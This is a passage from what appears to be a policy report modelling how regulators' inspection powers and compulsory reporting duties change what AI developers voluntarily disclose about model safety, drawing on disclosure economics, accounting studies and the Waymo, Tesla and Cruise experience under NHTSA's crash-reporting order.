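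This works only if the developer loses something by waiting to see whether the inspectors find the invoice. If it may still hand over the result after they find it, and the regulator treats late evidence like early evidence, it will wait. Its choice is then the same as in the file search, and early volunteering falls back to 0.44.

### When inspection spares the developer a cost

The outlook for the regulator is worse in the example based on Verrecchia's model. Here everyone knows that the developer has evidence, and disclosure costs it *c* = 0.1. Inspectors learn the evidence of a silent developer with probability *q*, in which case the developer doesn't pay the cost. A developer at the threshold is indifferent when

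*t* − *c* = *qt* + (1 − *q*)*t*/2, or *t* = 2*c*/(1 − *q*)

Without inspectors, the threshold *t* is 0.2 and 80% of developers volunteer. If inspectors learn the safety of half the silent developers (*q* = 0.5), the threshold doubles to 0.4 and only 60% volunteer. Inspections reveal the safety of another 20%, so the total is still 80%. The drop in volunteering fully offsets the gain from inspections for any *q* up to 0.8, the point at which nobody volunteers, because the share of developers whose safety remains unknown, (1 − *q*)*t*, stays at 2*c*.

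The total stays the same, but inspectors change which developers the regulator has information about. Without inspectors, it has no exact information about the least safe fifth of developers. With them, it gets exact information on half of that fifth but loses half of its information about the next fifth. A regulator that cares mostly about the most dangerous models might accept that exchange.

The regulator is worse off by another common measure, the average squared error, which is the squared difference between its estimate and a developer's true safety, averaged over all developers. The inspection power quadruples this error, from 0.0007 to 0.0027, because the developers whose exact safety the regulator does not know now range from 0 to 0.4 instead of from 0 to 0.2. Inspectors would have to succeed more than 99% of the time to bring the error below its level without inspections.

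| Case | Threshold | Volunteered | Learned only by inspection | Total information | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25% of developers have no evidence; disclosure is free** | | | | | |
| No inspection | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.037 |
| Regulator tests the model, success rate 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.012 |
| Inspectors search the files, success rate 2/3 | 0.414 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.029 |
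| The same search with a concealment penalty of 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.028 |
| Inspectors establish who has evidence | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.021 |
| **All developers have evidence; disclosure costs 0.1** | | | | | |
| No inspection | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.0007 |
| Inspectors learn the evidence, success rate 1/2 | 0.400 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.0027 |

The upper and lower parts of the table describe different populations, so the figures are comparable only within each part.

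The complete crowding out depends on inspection costing the developer less than disclosure. If inspection also costs 0.1, the condition becomes *t* − *c* = *q*(*t* − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c* whatever the value of *q*. Volunteering stays at 0.80 and total information rises to 0.90. Whether inspection costs less depends on the kind of cost. An inspector who reads the raw records saves the developer the staff time needed to write a clear report, but the risk that a secret leaks from the regulator's office is about the same whether the developer sent the secret or an inspector copied it.

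### What the published theory proves

Frenkel and colleagues model a company's manager and a financial analyst, but they say that regulators and other outside sources would have a similar effect. The manager may have learned something about the company's value. The analyst may discover the same information, with a probability that depends on whether the manager has it, and always publishes it truthfully.

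They prove that the effect on disclosure depends on one ratio, the chance that the analyst finds nothing when the manager is uninformed divided by the chance that the analyst finds nothing when the manager is informed. The manager discloses less than she would with no analyst if the ratio is above 1, and more if it is below 1. When the regulator tests the AI model, the ratio is 1. In the file search it is 3, because inspectors always find nothing when the developer has no evidence and find nothing a third of the time when it has some. The ratio is below 1 only if inspectors find evidence more often when the developer has none, perhaps because they can run tests that the developer lacks the expertise to run.

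With a small change in the assumptions, the regulator's own test is no longer neutral. In one of their examples, for one AI model in ten, no available test produces any evidence about safety. When the regulator's test produces no evidence, the regulator therefore thinks it slightly more likely that the developer's tests produced none either. With the other numbers unchanged, the ratio rises to 1.8, the threshold rises to 0.38, and volunteering falls from 0.50 to 0.47.

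Their second main result is more encouraging for regulators. More outside discovery always reduces the average squared error, even when it crowds out disclosure. The companies that fall silent are near the threshold, which is also the market's estimate for a silent company, so investors hardly misjudge them. The analyst, by contrast, uncovers some of the worst news, from companies that never volunteered it and that investors had valued much too highly.

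This argument holds only if disclosure is free. With a disclosure cost, a developer at the threshold is safer than the regulator assumes silent developers to be. Its silence therefore misleads the regulator, which is why the squared error rises in the bottom row of the table.

Evidence from stock markets is consistent with outside scrutiny reducing voluntary disclosure while increasing the total information available. When brokerages merged or closed, some companies lost analysts for reasons unrelated to their own news, and those companies then issued more earnings guidance. Their shares became harder to trade, a sign that some traders knew more than others, and the extra guidance made up for only part of the loss. But analysts have no power to search a company's files, and managers deal with them differently than with officials who can impose fines.

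### When the regulator has evidence of its own

In the calculations so far, inspectors uncover the same fact the developer knows. A government test may instead produce separate evidence, with its own errors. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) study people who each hold imperfect evidence about the same question and whose errors are independent.

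The argument starts from a result about disagreement. If Anne thinks a model is less safe than Bob does, she expects new evidence to lower Bob's estimate of its safety on average, because she thinks it will tend to support her view, while Bob expects the same evidence to raise Anne's estimate. A developer that hides evidence is in Anne's position, since it thinks the model is less safe than the regulator does because it knows something the regulator does not.

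What the developer expects from outside evidence depends on what its decision costs:

- If neither disclosure nor concealment has a cost, a developer at the threshold agrees with the regulator's estimate for silent developers. It doesn't expect outside evidence to move that estimate in either direction, so its decision stays the same.
- If concealment has a cost, the developer at the threshold knows that its model is less safe than the regulator thinks. It expects outside evidence to bring the estimate down, which makes silence less attractive, and it volunteers more.
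- If disclosure has a cost, the developer at the threshold knows that its model is safer than the regulator thinks. It expects outside evidence to correct the estimate without its having to pay, and it volunteers less.

In the case with a disclosure cost, Kartik and colleagues find that better outside evidence can leave the decision maker worse off. The squared errors in the table agree with this result, although the inspectors there see the developer's own evidence. Kartik and colleagues also assume that a person's payoff rises in proportion to the decision maker's estimate. For some people who fear a very bad estimate much more than they value a very good one, the effects of both costs reverse. A developer facing a possible ban might well have that fear.

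An appendix to the same paper covers a critic who holds the same evidence as the developer but wants the opposite decision. If disclosure is free, each volunteers less than it would alone. When both are silent, the decision maker considers that the critic may have seen the evidence and found nothing damaging in it. A law that protects whistleblowers might affect developers in this way, because a developer's silence is less worrying when staff who would raise an alarm have also said nothing.

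*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) applies the theorem to voluntary tests. A person who privately knows something about their own quality decides whether to pay for a test with a public result. The more informative the test is, the fewer people take it, because the weakest person who takes it benefits from being grouped with people of higher quality, and a more accurate test reduces that benefit. If the same logic applies to voluntary testing by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, better tests could lead some developers to decline, which they can't do under a compulsory power like Article 92.

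The main result of *Competing Information Sources* (Einhorn, 2017) is that a company may move from full disclosure to partial, selective disclosure because it expects traders to get information elsewhere. The company might disclose or withhold any piece of news, good or bad, and its share price can fall when it discloses. Frenkel and colleagues attribute the strategy in Einhorn's model to the gap between what a manager knows and what the manager can disclose. AI developers have a similar gap when staff suspect a problem that no test has confirmed.

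These models take as given how likely a developer is to have evidence, except possibly Einhorn's, whose abstract doesn't address the point. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017), experts choose whether to gather costly evidence that they can later conceal. When one expert gathers more, the others gather less, and the decision maker may be better off consulting a single biased expert. By the same reasoning, a developer that expects thorough government testing might do less of its own.

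### Limited staff and predictable inspections

A regulator with too few inspectors can search every silent developer's files superficially or search some of them thoroughly. The earlier, superficial search covered everyone but missed a third of the evidence. Suppose the regulator instead picks two-thirds of the silent developers at random and finds all the evidence in their files. If it finds nothing in a developer's files, it knows that developer has no evidence. Its estimate for the developers it didn't search stays at 1/3. Volunteering remains at 0.50 instead of falling to 0.44, and total information is 0.67 instead of 0.65. The totals are close, but thorough spot checks never falsely clear a developer, and with them any concealment penalty raises volunteering.

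Limited staff can also produce two very different outcomes from the same rules. Suppose the regulator has enough inspectors to search a third of all developers thoroughly, and the concealment penalty is only 0.02. In one outcome, 54% of developers volunteer. The inspectors can then search only 72% of the silent ones, so hiding evidence succeeds often enough to be worthwhile for some developers. In the other, all 75% with evidence volunteer. The inspectors can then search every one of the remaining quarter, so no developer can hide evidence. A regulator that starts with a backlog could remain stuck in the first outcome, even though it has enough staff to sustain the second.

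Developers may also know in advance where inspectors will look. Without a penalty, this doesn't change what the regulator learns. With a penalty, developers that expect an inspection disclose first to avoid it, while the others behave as if no penalty existed. In the file search with a penalty of 0.1, advance notice raises volunteering from 0.58 to 0.65 but lowers total information from 0.69 to 0.65. Counting voluntary disclosures would therefore make announced inspections look better than surprise ones, even though the regulator learns less from them.

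Developers could also respond by keeping sensitive results out of the files that inspectors search. If this halves the inspectors' success rate to one third, a penalty of 0.1 barely raises volunteering, to 0.51, and total information drops to 0.59.

Real safety evidence covers many subjects, from hacking to deception. If results on different subjects are unrelated and the regulator judges each separately, the calculations apply to each subject on its own, and a power to inspect hacking tests doesn't affect what developers volunteer about deception. But records are rarely that separate, and a search for hacking results may turn up a schedule of every test the developer ran. Like the invoice in the earlier example, that schedule encourages developers to volunteer their results on the other subjects, provided they must decide before they learn whether inspectors have found it.

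Unreliable tests might also make a developer's pattern of silence harder for a regulator to interpret. This is an inference from *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024), which models a manager deciding what to disclose when outside news may be false and is more likely to be accurate if she has information. If she must decide before seeing the news, no fixed rule about what to disclose is stable, and there is no longer a simple threshold for disclosure.

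### Two models written about AI

Two models of AI regulation examine how much companies invest in safety and how hard auditors work. Neither covers the choice to volunteer evidence, but each gives a reason to doubt an assumption behind the calculations above.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for hospitals. The builder invests in performance and safety first, the specialist adds to both, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either of them. If a weak minimum applies only to the specialist, the final product can be less safe than with no rule. The builder knows the specialist must reach the minimum anyway, so it invests less and leaves the specialist to make up the difference.

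This backfiring happens only when the minimum is no higher than the safety level the two companies would have reached without regulation. It does not happen when the rule applies to the builder alone. With suitable minimums for both, the product can become safer and both companies better off, because each can count on the other to contribute. Laufer and colleagues prove the backfiring result for a class of games in which costs rise with the square of investment. The developer with a disclosure cost behaves much like the builder in their model, except that it relies on the inspectors to do part of its work. This can happen even if no law sets a weak standard.

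So far, the inspectors' success rate has been a fixed number. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) makes it depend on the auditors' own choices. It simulates a market of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. An auditor can pay for good tools and staff, which let it detect unsafe behaviour, or save the money and detect nothing. Companies know which kind of auditor they face before they decide how safe to be, but the government can't tell. Paying every auditor the same fee therefore doesn't help, because the auditors that detect nothing still make more profit.

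Bova and colleagues warn that if auditors are paid mainly for catching unsafe behaviour, good auditors will earn too little to cover their costs, because they deter companies from being unsafe and so have little to catch. The researchers recommend that governments pay auditors whatever they find, unless evidence emerges that an auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. This requires the government to keep a strong capacity of its own to monitor the market.

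Inspectors who look for hidden evidence could face the same problem. At a concealment penalty of 0.25, developers volunteer everything, so file searches find nothing hidden, and a finance ministry might take this as a reason to cut the inspectors' budget. If the cut lowered the inspectors' success rate from two-thirds to one-third, the penalty needed to keep every developer volunteering would rise fourfold to 1, which equals the full difference in safety between the least safe model and the safest.

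## What a compelled report does to the voluntary claims made beside it

California and New York rely mainly on reporting duties, not inspectors. A developer covered by such a duty decides what else to volunteer knowing what the regulator will already have read. It may volunteer less because the report leaves little to add, or more if the report gives readers a way to check its other claims.

### When the report leaves less to add

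In the example based on Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs 0.1, so developers below 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1 stay silent and the other 80% disclose voluntarily. Suppose a law makes every developer report, truthfully and at no cost, whether its model is in the safer or the less safe half of the scale.

A developer whose safety is 0.65 used to volunteer its evidence, because the regulator would otherwise have put its safety at 0.1. The compulsory report now shows that its safety is above 0.5. If the developer volunteers nothing more, the regulator puts its safety at 0.6, the average for silent developers in the upper half. Volunteering its evidence would raise that estimate by only 0.05, which isn't worth the 0.1 it would lose by doing so. Developers between 0 and 0.2 and between 0.5 and 0.7 now stay silent. They make up 40% of all developers, twice as many as before.

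| What every developer must report | Volunteer exact evidence | Safety known exactly | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 0.0007 |
| Which half of the range it is in | 60% | 60% | 0.0013 |
| Which fifth | 0% | 0% | 0.0033 |
| Which tenth | 0% | 0% | 0.0008 |
| Which twelfth | 0% | 0% | 0.0006 |
| Its exact safety, but only if below 0.2 | 60% | 80% | 0.0007 |

In the second row, the regulator receives an extra report from every developer, but its average squared error is double what it was without one. With five bands, nobody volunteers anything, and the error is five times what it was without the duty. The report has to sort developers into at least twelve bands before the regulator's estimates are better than they were with no report. A coarse rating can therefore make those estimates worse, at least where disclosure is costly and developers were already volunteering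 a lot.

The last row shows a duty to report only bad news. Developers below 0.2 now have to report, so the regulator knows that any silent developer is at 0.2 or above. Those between 0.2 and 0.4 used to volunteer evidence and now stay silent. The drop in voluntary reports exactly offsets the compelled ones, so total information is unchanged. But the regulator now gets evidence about the most dangerous models instead of middling ones, which looks better for a safety regulator.

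*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds the same pattern when the threat comes from lawsuits. If a company risks being sued for hiding bad news, investors find its silence reassuring, and it has less need to announce good news. Marinovic and Varas still think a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to the market, especially information that would be useful to competitors.

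Some economists see the fall in volunteering as a benefit. *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, by Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue, presents a theory in which companies disclose too much when left alone, and a well-designed duty to report bad news replaces some of the excess. In the example above, each developer spends 0.1 largely to avoid being mistaken for another. But a regulator that could use the evidence to prevent an accident has less reason to consider it excessive.

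These duties are all perfectly enforced, but Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, model one that isn't. Some companies don't know their own value, but those that know it is below a set threshold must disclose it. Enforcers are more likely to catch a company the further it is below the threshold, and its fine is a multiple of the amount by which investors overvalued it. If enforcers are certain to catch the worst company and the fine equals the overvaluation, only companies in the lower half of the range below the threshold obey. Those in the upper half illegally stay silent, because they are less likely to be caught and their fines would be smaller.

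Stronger enforcement makes more companies comply. It also raises the average value of the companies that stay silent, so fewer companies above the line volunteer information. In Franke and Simons's model, the second effect is larger, so fewer companies disclose overall. But investors misprice companies less on average, so the audience is again better informed despite receiving fewer disclosures.

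The balance differs if disclosure is free but a quarter of developers have no evidence, as in the example based on Dye's model. A perfectly enforced duty to report evidence below 0.2 lowers the share of developers who volunteer evidence from 50% to 43%. But it also makes another 15% report, so the total share disclosing evidence rises to 58%.

### When the report makes other claims believable

The models so far cover only verifiable evidence, but much of what a developer might tell a regulator is impossible to check at the time. If a later compulsory report could contradict such a claim, the developer has a reason to make it only when it is true.

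Suppose a developer gains 0.3 by overstating a model's safety, keeps that gain even if caught, and loses 1 if caught. It gains on average by overstating as long as the chance of being caught is below 0.3. If a compelled report raises the chance above 0.3, only developers with safe models make the claim, so the regulator can believe it. The duty to report then gives those developers a reason to volunteer the claim, which they wouldn't have if nobody believed it.

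A company's annual accounts may contain little that investors don't already know, but they let investors check what managers said earlier in the year, which gives investors reason to take those statements seriously. Accountants call this the confirmation hypothesis. Gigler and Hemmer (1998) made an early version of the argument in *On the Frequency, Quality, and Informational Role of Mandatory Financial Reports*.

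Someone caught making a false claim can suffer for it even if no court or regulator punishes them. Stocken (2000), in *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure*, models a manager who repeatedly makes uncheckable statements to an investor. The manager almost always tells the truth if the manager is patient enough, the accounting report is useful enough for judging past statements, and the investor judges the manager's record over a long enough period. If the two met only once, the investor would learn nothing from the manager.

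A simplified example shows how a developer's patience and the quality of the report can substitute for each other. Suppose being believed is worth 0.1 to a developer at each future model release, and it values each release at 90% of the one before. Its reputation is then worth 0.9 today, and it won't risk that for a gain of 0.3 from dishonesty if the chance of exposure is above one third. At 80%, its reputation is worth 0.4, and the chance of exposure has to be above three quarters to keep it honest. At 70%, its reputation is worth less than 0.3, and even certain exposure won't keep it honest. A developer that thinks the next year will decide whether it survives could well be that impatient.

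A compelled report can make a voluntary claim more credible only if the report could confirm or contradict it. A duty to report incidents could expose a false claim that a developer's agents never leave their test environments. It would do little to test a claim that the developer's monitoring would catch a deceptive model, because a developer with poor monitoring would find few incidents to report.

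### What silence means after a report on something else

A required report on one subject can also change how the regulator interprets silence on another. Einhorn (2005), in *The Nature of the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, models a company that has two related pieces of information and must report one of them. She shows that what the company has to disclose strongly influences what it chooses to disclose.

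Suppose a developer must report its security incidents but may choose whether to disclose a test of how well its model resists misuse. After a bad incident report, the regulator expects the test result to be between 0 and 0.8, and after a good one, between 0.2 and 1. Three quarters of developers have run the test, and disclosure is free. By the same calculation as in Dye's model, a developer that has run the test withholds a result in the bottom third of the expected range, which is below 0.27 after a bad report and below 0.47 after a good one. A developer with a result of 0.4 therefore discloses it after a bad report but withholds it after a good one, because the regulator assumes a better result when a developer with a good report stays silent. A regulator should therefore be careful about treating a clean incident record as a reason not to ask about tests.

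The law on withheld information affects this reading too, sometimes perversely. *Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) starts from Dye's 2017 result that when the seller of an asset must later compensate buyers for hiding bad news, raising the compensation makes the seller disclose less. Buyers know they will get money back if the seller deceived them, so they pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more profitable.

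With the numbers used for Dye's earlier model, and assuming withheld evidence always comes out eventually, the rate of volunteering is 0.50 without compensation, 0.46 if buyers recover half of what they overpaid, and 0.375 if they recover all of it. The concealment penalty discussed for file searches increases volunteering because it is a fixed fine paid to the state. It insures nobody, and even a developer whose evidence is only slightly bad stands to lose by withholding it.

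Gietzmann and Ostaszewski argue that Dye's result need not hold when a company gets private news at random times between two compulsory reports. Investors become steadily more pessimistic while the company is silent, because hidden bad news becomes more likely. If the next compulsory report is worse than even these lowered expectations, shareholders can claim damages for the difference. Dye's result holds when damages are low, with managers disclosing only the better news, but managers may switch to disclosing everything as it arrives if damages are high enough. The switch comes sooner if the law ignores small shortfalls, so in this model a rule that looks lenient increases disclosure.

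The argument depends on a compulsory report that comes out on a known date and reveals the company's true condition. Quarterly summaries of the kind SB 53 requires meet the first condition, but it is much less certain that they reveal enough for anyone to recognise a shortfall.

### Evidence from company accounts

Accounting researchers have looked for both effects in what listed companies tell investors. They usually measure voluntary disclosure by earnings forecasts. Managers choose whether to issue these forecasts, and investors can later check them against the company's audited accounts.

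Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, used the fees that companies pay their auditors to measure how thoroughly the auditors check the accounts. Companies that paid more issued forecasts more often, and these were more specific, timely and accurate. Share prices also reacted more strongly to their forecasts, as we would expect if investors found them more believable.

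The law requires the audit, but the company has a say in how much to spend on it. Ball and colleagues interpret the pattern as companies committing to more checking when their managers forecast more. This supports the idea that checking and voluntary disclosure go together, but it is weaker evidence that a check imposed from outside would increase voluntary disclosure, because a company with nothing to hide might choose plenty of both. Ball and colleagues also warn against applying their results to non-financial disclosures, because few other claims can be tested as directly as a profit forecast, which can be compared with the profit later announced. That warning applies to most claims about AI safety.

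A similarly titled paper, *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure*, repeats the analysis for 30 countries outside the United States between 2004 and 2010 and finds the same link with three measures of audit effort. The link is weaker in countries that protect investors well, perhaps because managers there have other reasons to be truthful and an audit adds less.

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 comes closer to an experiment, because it forced the firm's clients to find new auditors. Frankel, Kalay and colleagues (2017), in *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that these companies then issued more frequent and more precise forecasts. In quarters with bad news, less of their share-price movement came around the earnings announcement, which suggests that the bad news had come out earlier. This is the most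 useful of the accounting results for a safety regulator, which needs bad news more than good. But Andersen fell over its part in the Enron scandal, and its former clients may have told investors more simply to show that they weren't another Enron.

Evidence of crowding out comes from 8-Ks, the reports that American listed companies must file soon after major events. In 2004 their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, lengthened the list of events that require one. Noh, So and Weber (2019), in *Voluntary and mandatory disclosures*, found that companies filing more 8-Ks gave less voluntary guidance, and that this relation became stronger after the change. Before 2004, a rise in 8-Ks tended to accompany falling profits, but this tendency weakened afterwards. Noh and colleagues conclude that companies had started to use 8-Ks for news in general instead of mainly bad news, and so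 had less need for guidance.

The information may have moved to another channel rather than been lost. The rule also applied to all listed companies at once, while other American accounting rules were changing, so comparing the years before and after 2004 can't separate its effect from theirs.

In *Disclosure Substitution* (2023), Heinle, Samuels and Taylor studied the reverse case, in which companies leave something out of a required report. The SEC lets a company black out contract details that would help its competitors, such as the price an airline pays for aircraft. Across about 27,400 company-years, managers issued a forecast in 50% of the years without such a redaction, 59% of those with one and 72% of those with four or more.

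Much of this gap reflects differences between companies that redact and companies that don't. The raw gap is about 10 percentage points, but it shrinks to 3 when each company is compared with itself in other years. Redaction may not cause even those 3 points, because a company that has just signed a large contract has both secrets to protect and news to announce. Whatever the cause, if a company withholds a detail and volunteers a summary, a regulator that needed the detail is no better off.

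Companies can also volunteer statements about a number they are already required to report. American accounting rules in effect make companies forecast their tax rate for the year, and some managers volunteer a separate forecast of their own. Chen, Chi and Shevlin, in *A Tale of Two Forecasts*, found that managers did this more often when the company's taxes were complicated, and that the voluntary forecasts contained information the required ones lacked. Managers seem to have more to add to a required figure when it is hard to interpret.

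Reporting duties also affect companies they don't cover. Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2021), in *When you talk, I remain silent*, found that unregulated companies disclosed less when regulated ones had to publish reports. They cut back most where the regulated companies' reports revealed the most about the unregulated ones. Similarly, an AI developer too small to be covered by a law might publish less once its larger rivals' reports have made the risks of a type of model widely known. Counting disclosures only from developers under the duty would miss this reduction.

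All of this evidence is about investors, who set a price, so it doesn't measure what companies tell an official who can stop them from operating.

### Driverless cars

American regulation of driverless cars is closer to that situation. It moved from voluntary statements to compulsory reports within a few years. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. It suggested twelve topics, including how the company tested its cars and how they would behave after a crash. NHTSA did not require or approve the assessments. Waymo, Google's sister company, published the first that October, and others followed.

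The assessments mostly described methods and intentions, and readers could seldom tell from them how often a company's cars crashed. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and recommended in 2019 that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them, but NHTSA chose to require something different.

NHTSA's Standing General Order of June 2021 requires named companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The agency issued it under its existing power to demand information in investigations, turning an access power into a reporting duty. At first, companies had one day to report a serious crash and ten days to send an update. They reported less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly.

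A third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, relaxed these terms. Companies have five days to report a serious crash, and they do not have to report a minor one if they expect property damage of $1,000 or less. NHTSA publishes the reports, though companies can ask it to keep parts confidential.

The order collects crashes but not the miles driven, so NHTSA warns that the data can't be used to compare crash rates. A company with a good record can therefore still benefit from volunteering its mileage. In December 2023, Waymo researchers published a comparison based on 7.1 million miles without a human driver. Their cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 2.78 for human drivers in the same areas. Since September 2024, Waymo has also kept a public page with its mileage and crash rates. The page's data files include the report numbers from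 filings under the order, so an outsider can look up each crash in NHTSA's own records.

As the confirmation argument predicts, an outsider who doubts Waymo's crash count can compare it with reports that Waymo would be punished for falsifying. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also depends on its mileage and its choice of human benchmark, which are harder to check.

Waymo was volunteering safety data before the order. In October 2020, eight months earlier, it published data on 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, with 47 collisions, 29 of which had happened only in simulations of what the car would have done if its safety driver hadn't taken over. The order may have made later publications more believable and more frequent, but by then Waymo also had far more miles to report and new cities to persuade.

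Tesla responded differently to the same order, asking for its crash descriptions to be kept confidential, and they are blacked out in NHTSA's public files. It continued to publish safety statistics that use its own definition of a crash, so readers can't easily check them against the reports filed under the order.

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, volunteered favourable statistics and later gave regulators an incomplete account of its worst crash. In April 2023 it published a comparison in which its cars, over their first million driverless miles, had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers. On 2 October, in San Francisco, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

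The day after the crash, Cruise staff met several regulators and tried to show them the full video. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the staff had connection problems and never said aloud that the car had dragged the pedestrian, because they were relying on the video to show it. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

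Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. Losing its permits was a much bigger setback. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

Cruise was caught, like the overstater in the earlier example, but the threat of a penalty hadn't deterred it. Perhaps nobody at Cruise weighed the risk. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive. Penalties deter companies that mishandle a crisis less than they deter companies that weigh their options.

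A handful of companies in one industry is too small a sample to establish the average effect of a reporting duty. Waymo might have published as much without the order, and companies with worse records have less reason to publish. But NHTSA almost certainly learned more about crashes overall. Before the order, it had no national count of crashes involving these systems, and afterwards it received reports even from companies that volunteered nothing.

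### Which terms favour which effect

The effect of a compelled report on voluntary claims probably depends most on what the report must contain. NHTSA's order requires companies to report individual events, defined the same way for everyone, and leaves each company to add the mileage and make its own argument. If NHTSA had required a safety rating in five bands, a company in the middle of a band would have had little to gain from publishing more. For AI, a duty to report each escape from a test environment should leave more room for voluntary explanation than a duty to state whether the overall risk is low, medium or high.

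A compelled report can confirm a developer's voluntary claims if it is due after they are made. If it is due earlier, the developer has less left to announce voluntarily. Incident reports mostly come after a model's system card, so they can be used to check the card, provided its claims are specific enough to be proved wrong.

The check also works only if the same reader sees both the compelled report and the voluntary claim. Under SB 53 and the EU code, incident reports go to officials, who can compare them with what the developer told them in private. That should make private briefings more believable. A customer reading the system card can't make this comparison, and benefits only if the developer expects officials to contradict the card publicly.

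Finally, the penalty for an overstatement has to outweigh what the developer gains from it. If exaggerating a model's safety before its release would earn a developer $50 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation won't deter the developer, even if it is certain to be caught. Cruise's largest loss was its permission to operate, and none of the SB 53 penalties described earlier takes anything comparable from an AI developer. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows a comparable penalty, because the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

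## Whether developers run the tests at all

The calculations so far mostly treated the chance that a developer holds evidence as fixed. But developers choose which tests to run, and one that expects to hand over the results may skip some tests. Inspectors could then find every document in the developer's files and still learn very little.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The developer doesn't know which, but can find out for certain by running a test that costs 0.05. The developer's payoff is the regulator's estimate of the model's safety (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe) minus the cost of any test.

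Suppose first that the law requires developers to disclose every result, and that they obey. A developer that reports nothing can't have tested, so the regulator's estimate stays at 0.5 and the developer gets 0.5. If it tests, it is equally likely to get 1 or 0, for an average of 0.45 after subtracting the cost of testing. So it doesn't test, and the regulator learns nothing.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and the regulator can't see who has tested. If the regulator still put silent developers at 0.5, a developer could test in secret, publish a good result and hide a bad one. That would earn it 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.70, more than the 0.5 it would get without testing, so every developer would test. A regulator that understands this treats silence as a bad result and puts silent developers at 0. Developers still test, because testing yields 0.45 and not testing yields 0. The regulator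 therefore learns whether each model is safe, even when the developer publishes nothing.

The developer's payoff is higher under a duty to disclose, at 0.50 instead of 0.45, because it can stay ignorant without looking suspicious. A company's support for a disclosure rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule will produce disclosures.

### What the economic papers assume

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) first showed the paradox that a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Their model assumes that testing is free. If the test were free in the example above, a developer under a duty to disclose would get 0.5 on average whether or not it tested, so slight risk aversion would be enough to deter it from testing.

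Less testing isn't necessarily a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise the value of what is sold from information that only changes who gains from the sale. He finds that voluntary disclosure makes people gather too much information, and favours mandatory disclosure for sellers. In his model, the seller and buyer know equally little before anyone investigates, and the seller has all the bargaining power. The seller can therefore charge the buyer for the full value of useful information, and if required to disclose what it finds, it investigates exactly when that is worthwhile.

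In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) drop the assumption that sellers capture the full value. Each firm in their model can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. Firms differ in what this costs them, and consumers can't tell whether a silent firm has investigated. Freedom to stay silent makes investigating more attractive because a firm can hide bad news, and because a firm that hasn't investigated suffers when consumers suspect it of hiding some. More firms therefore investigate than under a duty to disclose, but some of what they find stays hidden. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society.

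In a numerical version of the model, a small change in the cost of testing can determine whether voluntary disclosure or a disclosure duty is better. A product costs nothing to make and is equally likely to be harmless or to cause each buyer harm worth 0.8. Buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Knowing the harm is worth 0.04 to the seller under a disclosure duty, because it can adjust its price to the result, and at least 0.08 under voluntary disclosure. If a test costs 0.05 or 0.07, the seller therefore tests only when disclosure is voluntary. The total benefit to buyers and seller under the duty is 0.135 in both cases. Under voluntary disclosure it is 0.145 if the test costs 0.05, but only 0.125 if the test costs 0.07, so the duty is better at the higher cost.

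The assumption that sellers capture the full value of information seems badly wrong for AI safety. A developer that discovers and prevents a catastrophe earns little of what everyone else gains, so the tests that a disclosure duty discourages are more likely to be worth their cost.

Polinsky and Shavell also find that the choice of disclosure rule doesn't matter if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. Consumers expect full compensation, so they don't react to information about risk, while the firm wants to know the risk because it will have to pay for any harm. This result is hard to extend to catastrophes, since no AI company could pay for the harm from one.

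### Developers that already suspect a problem

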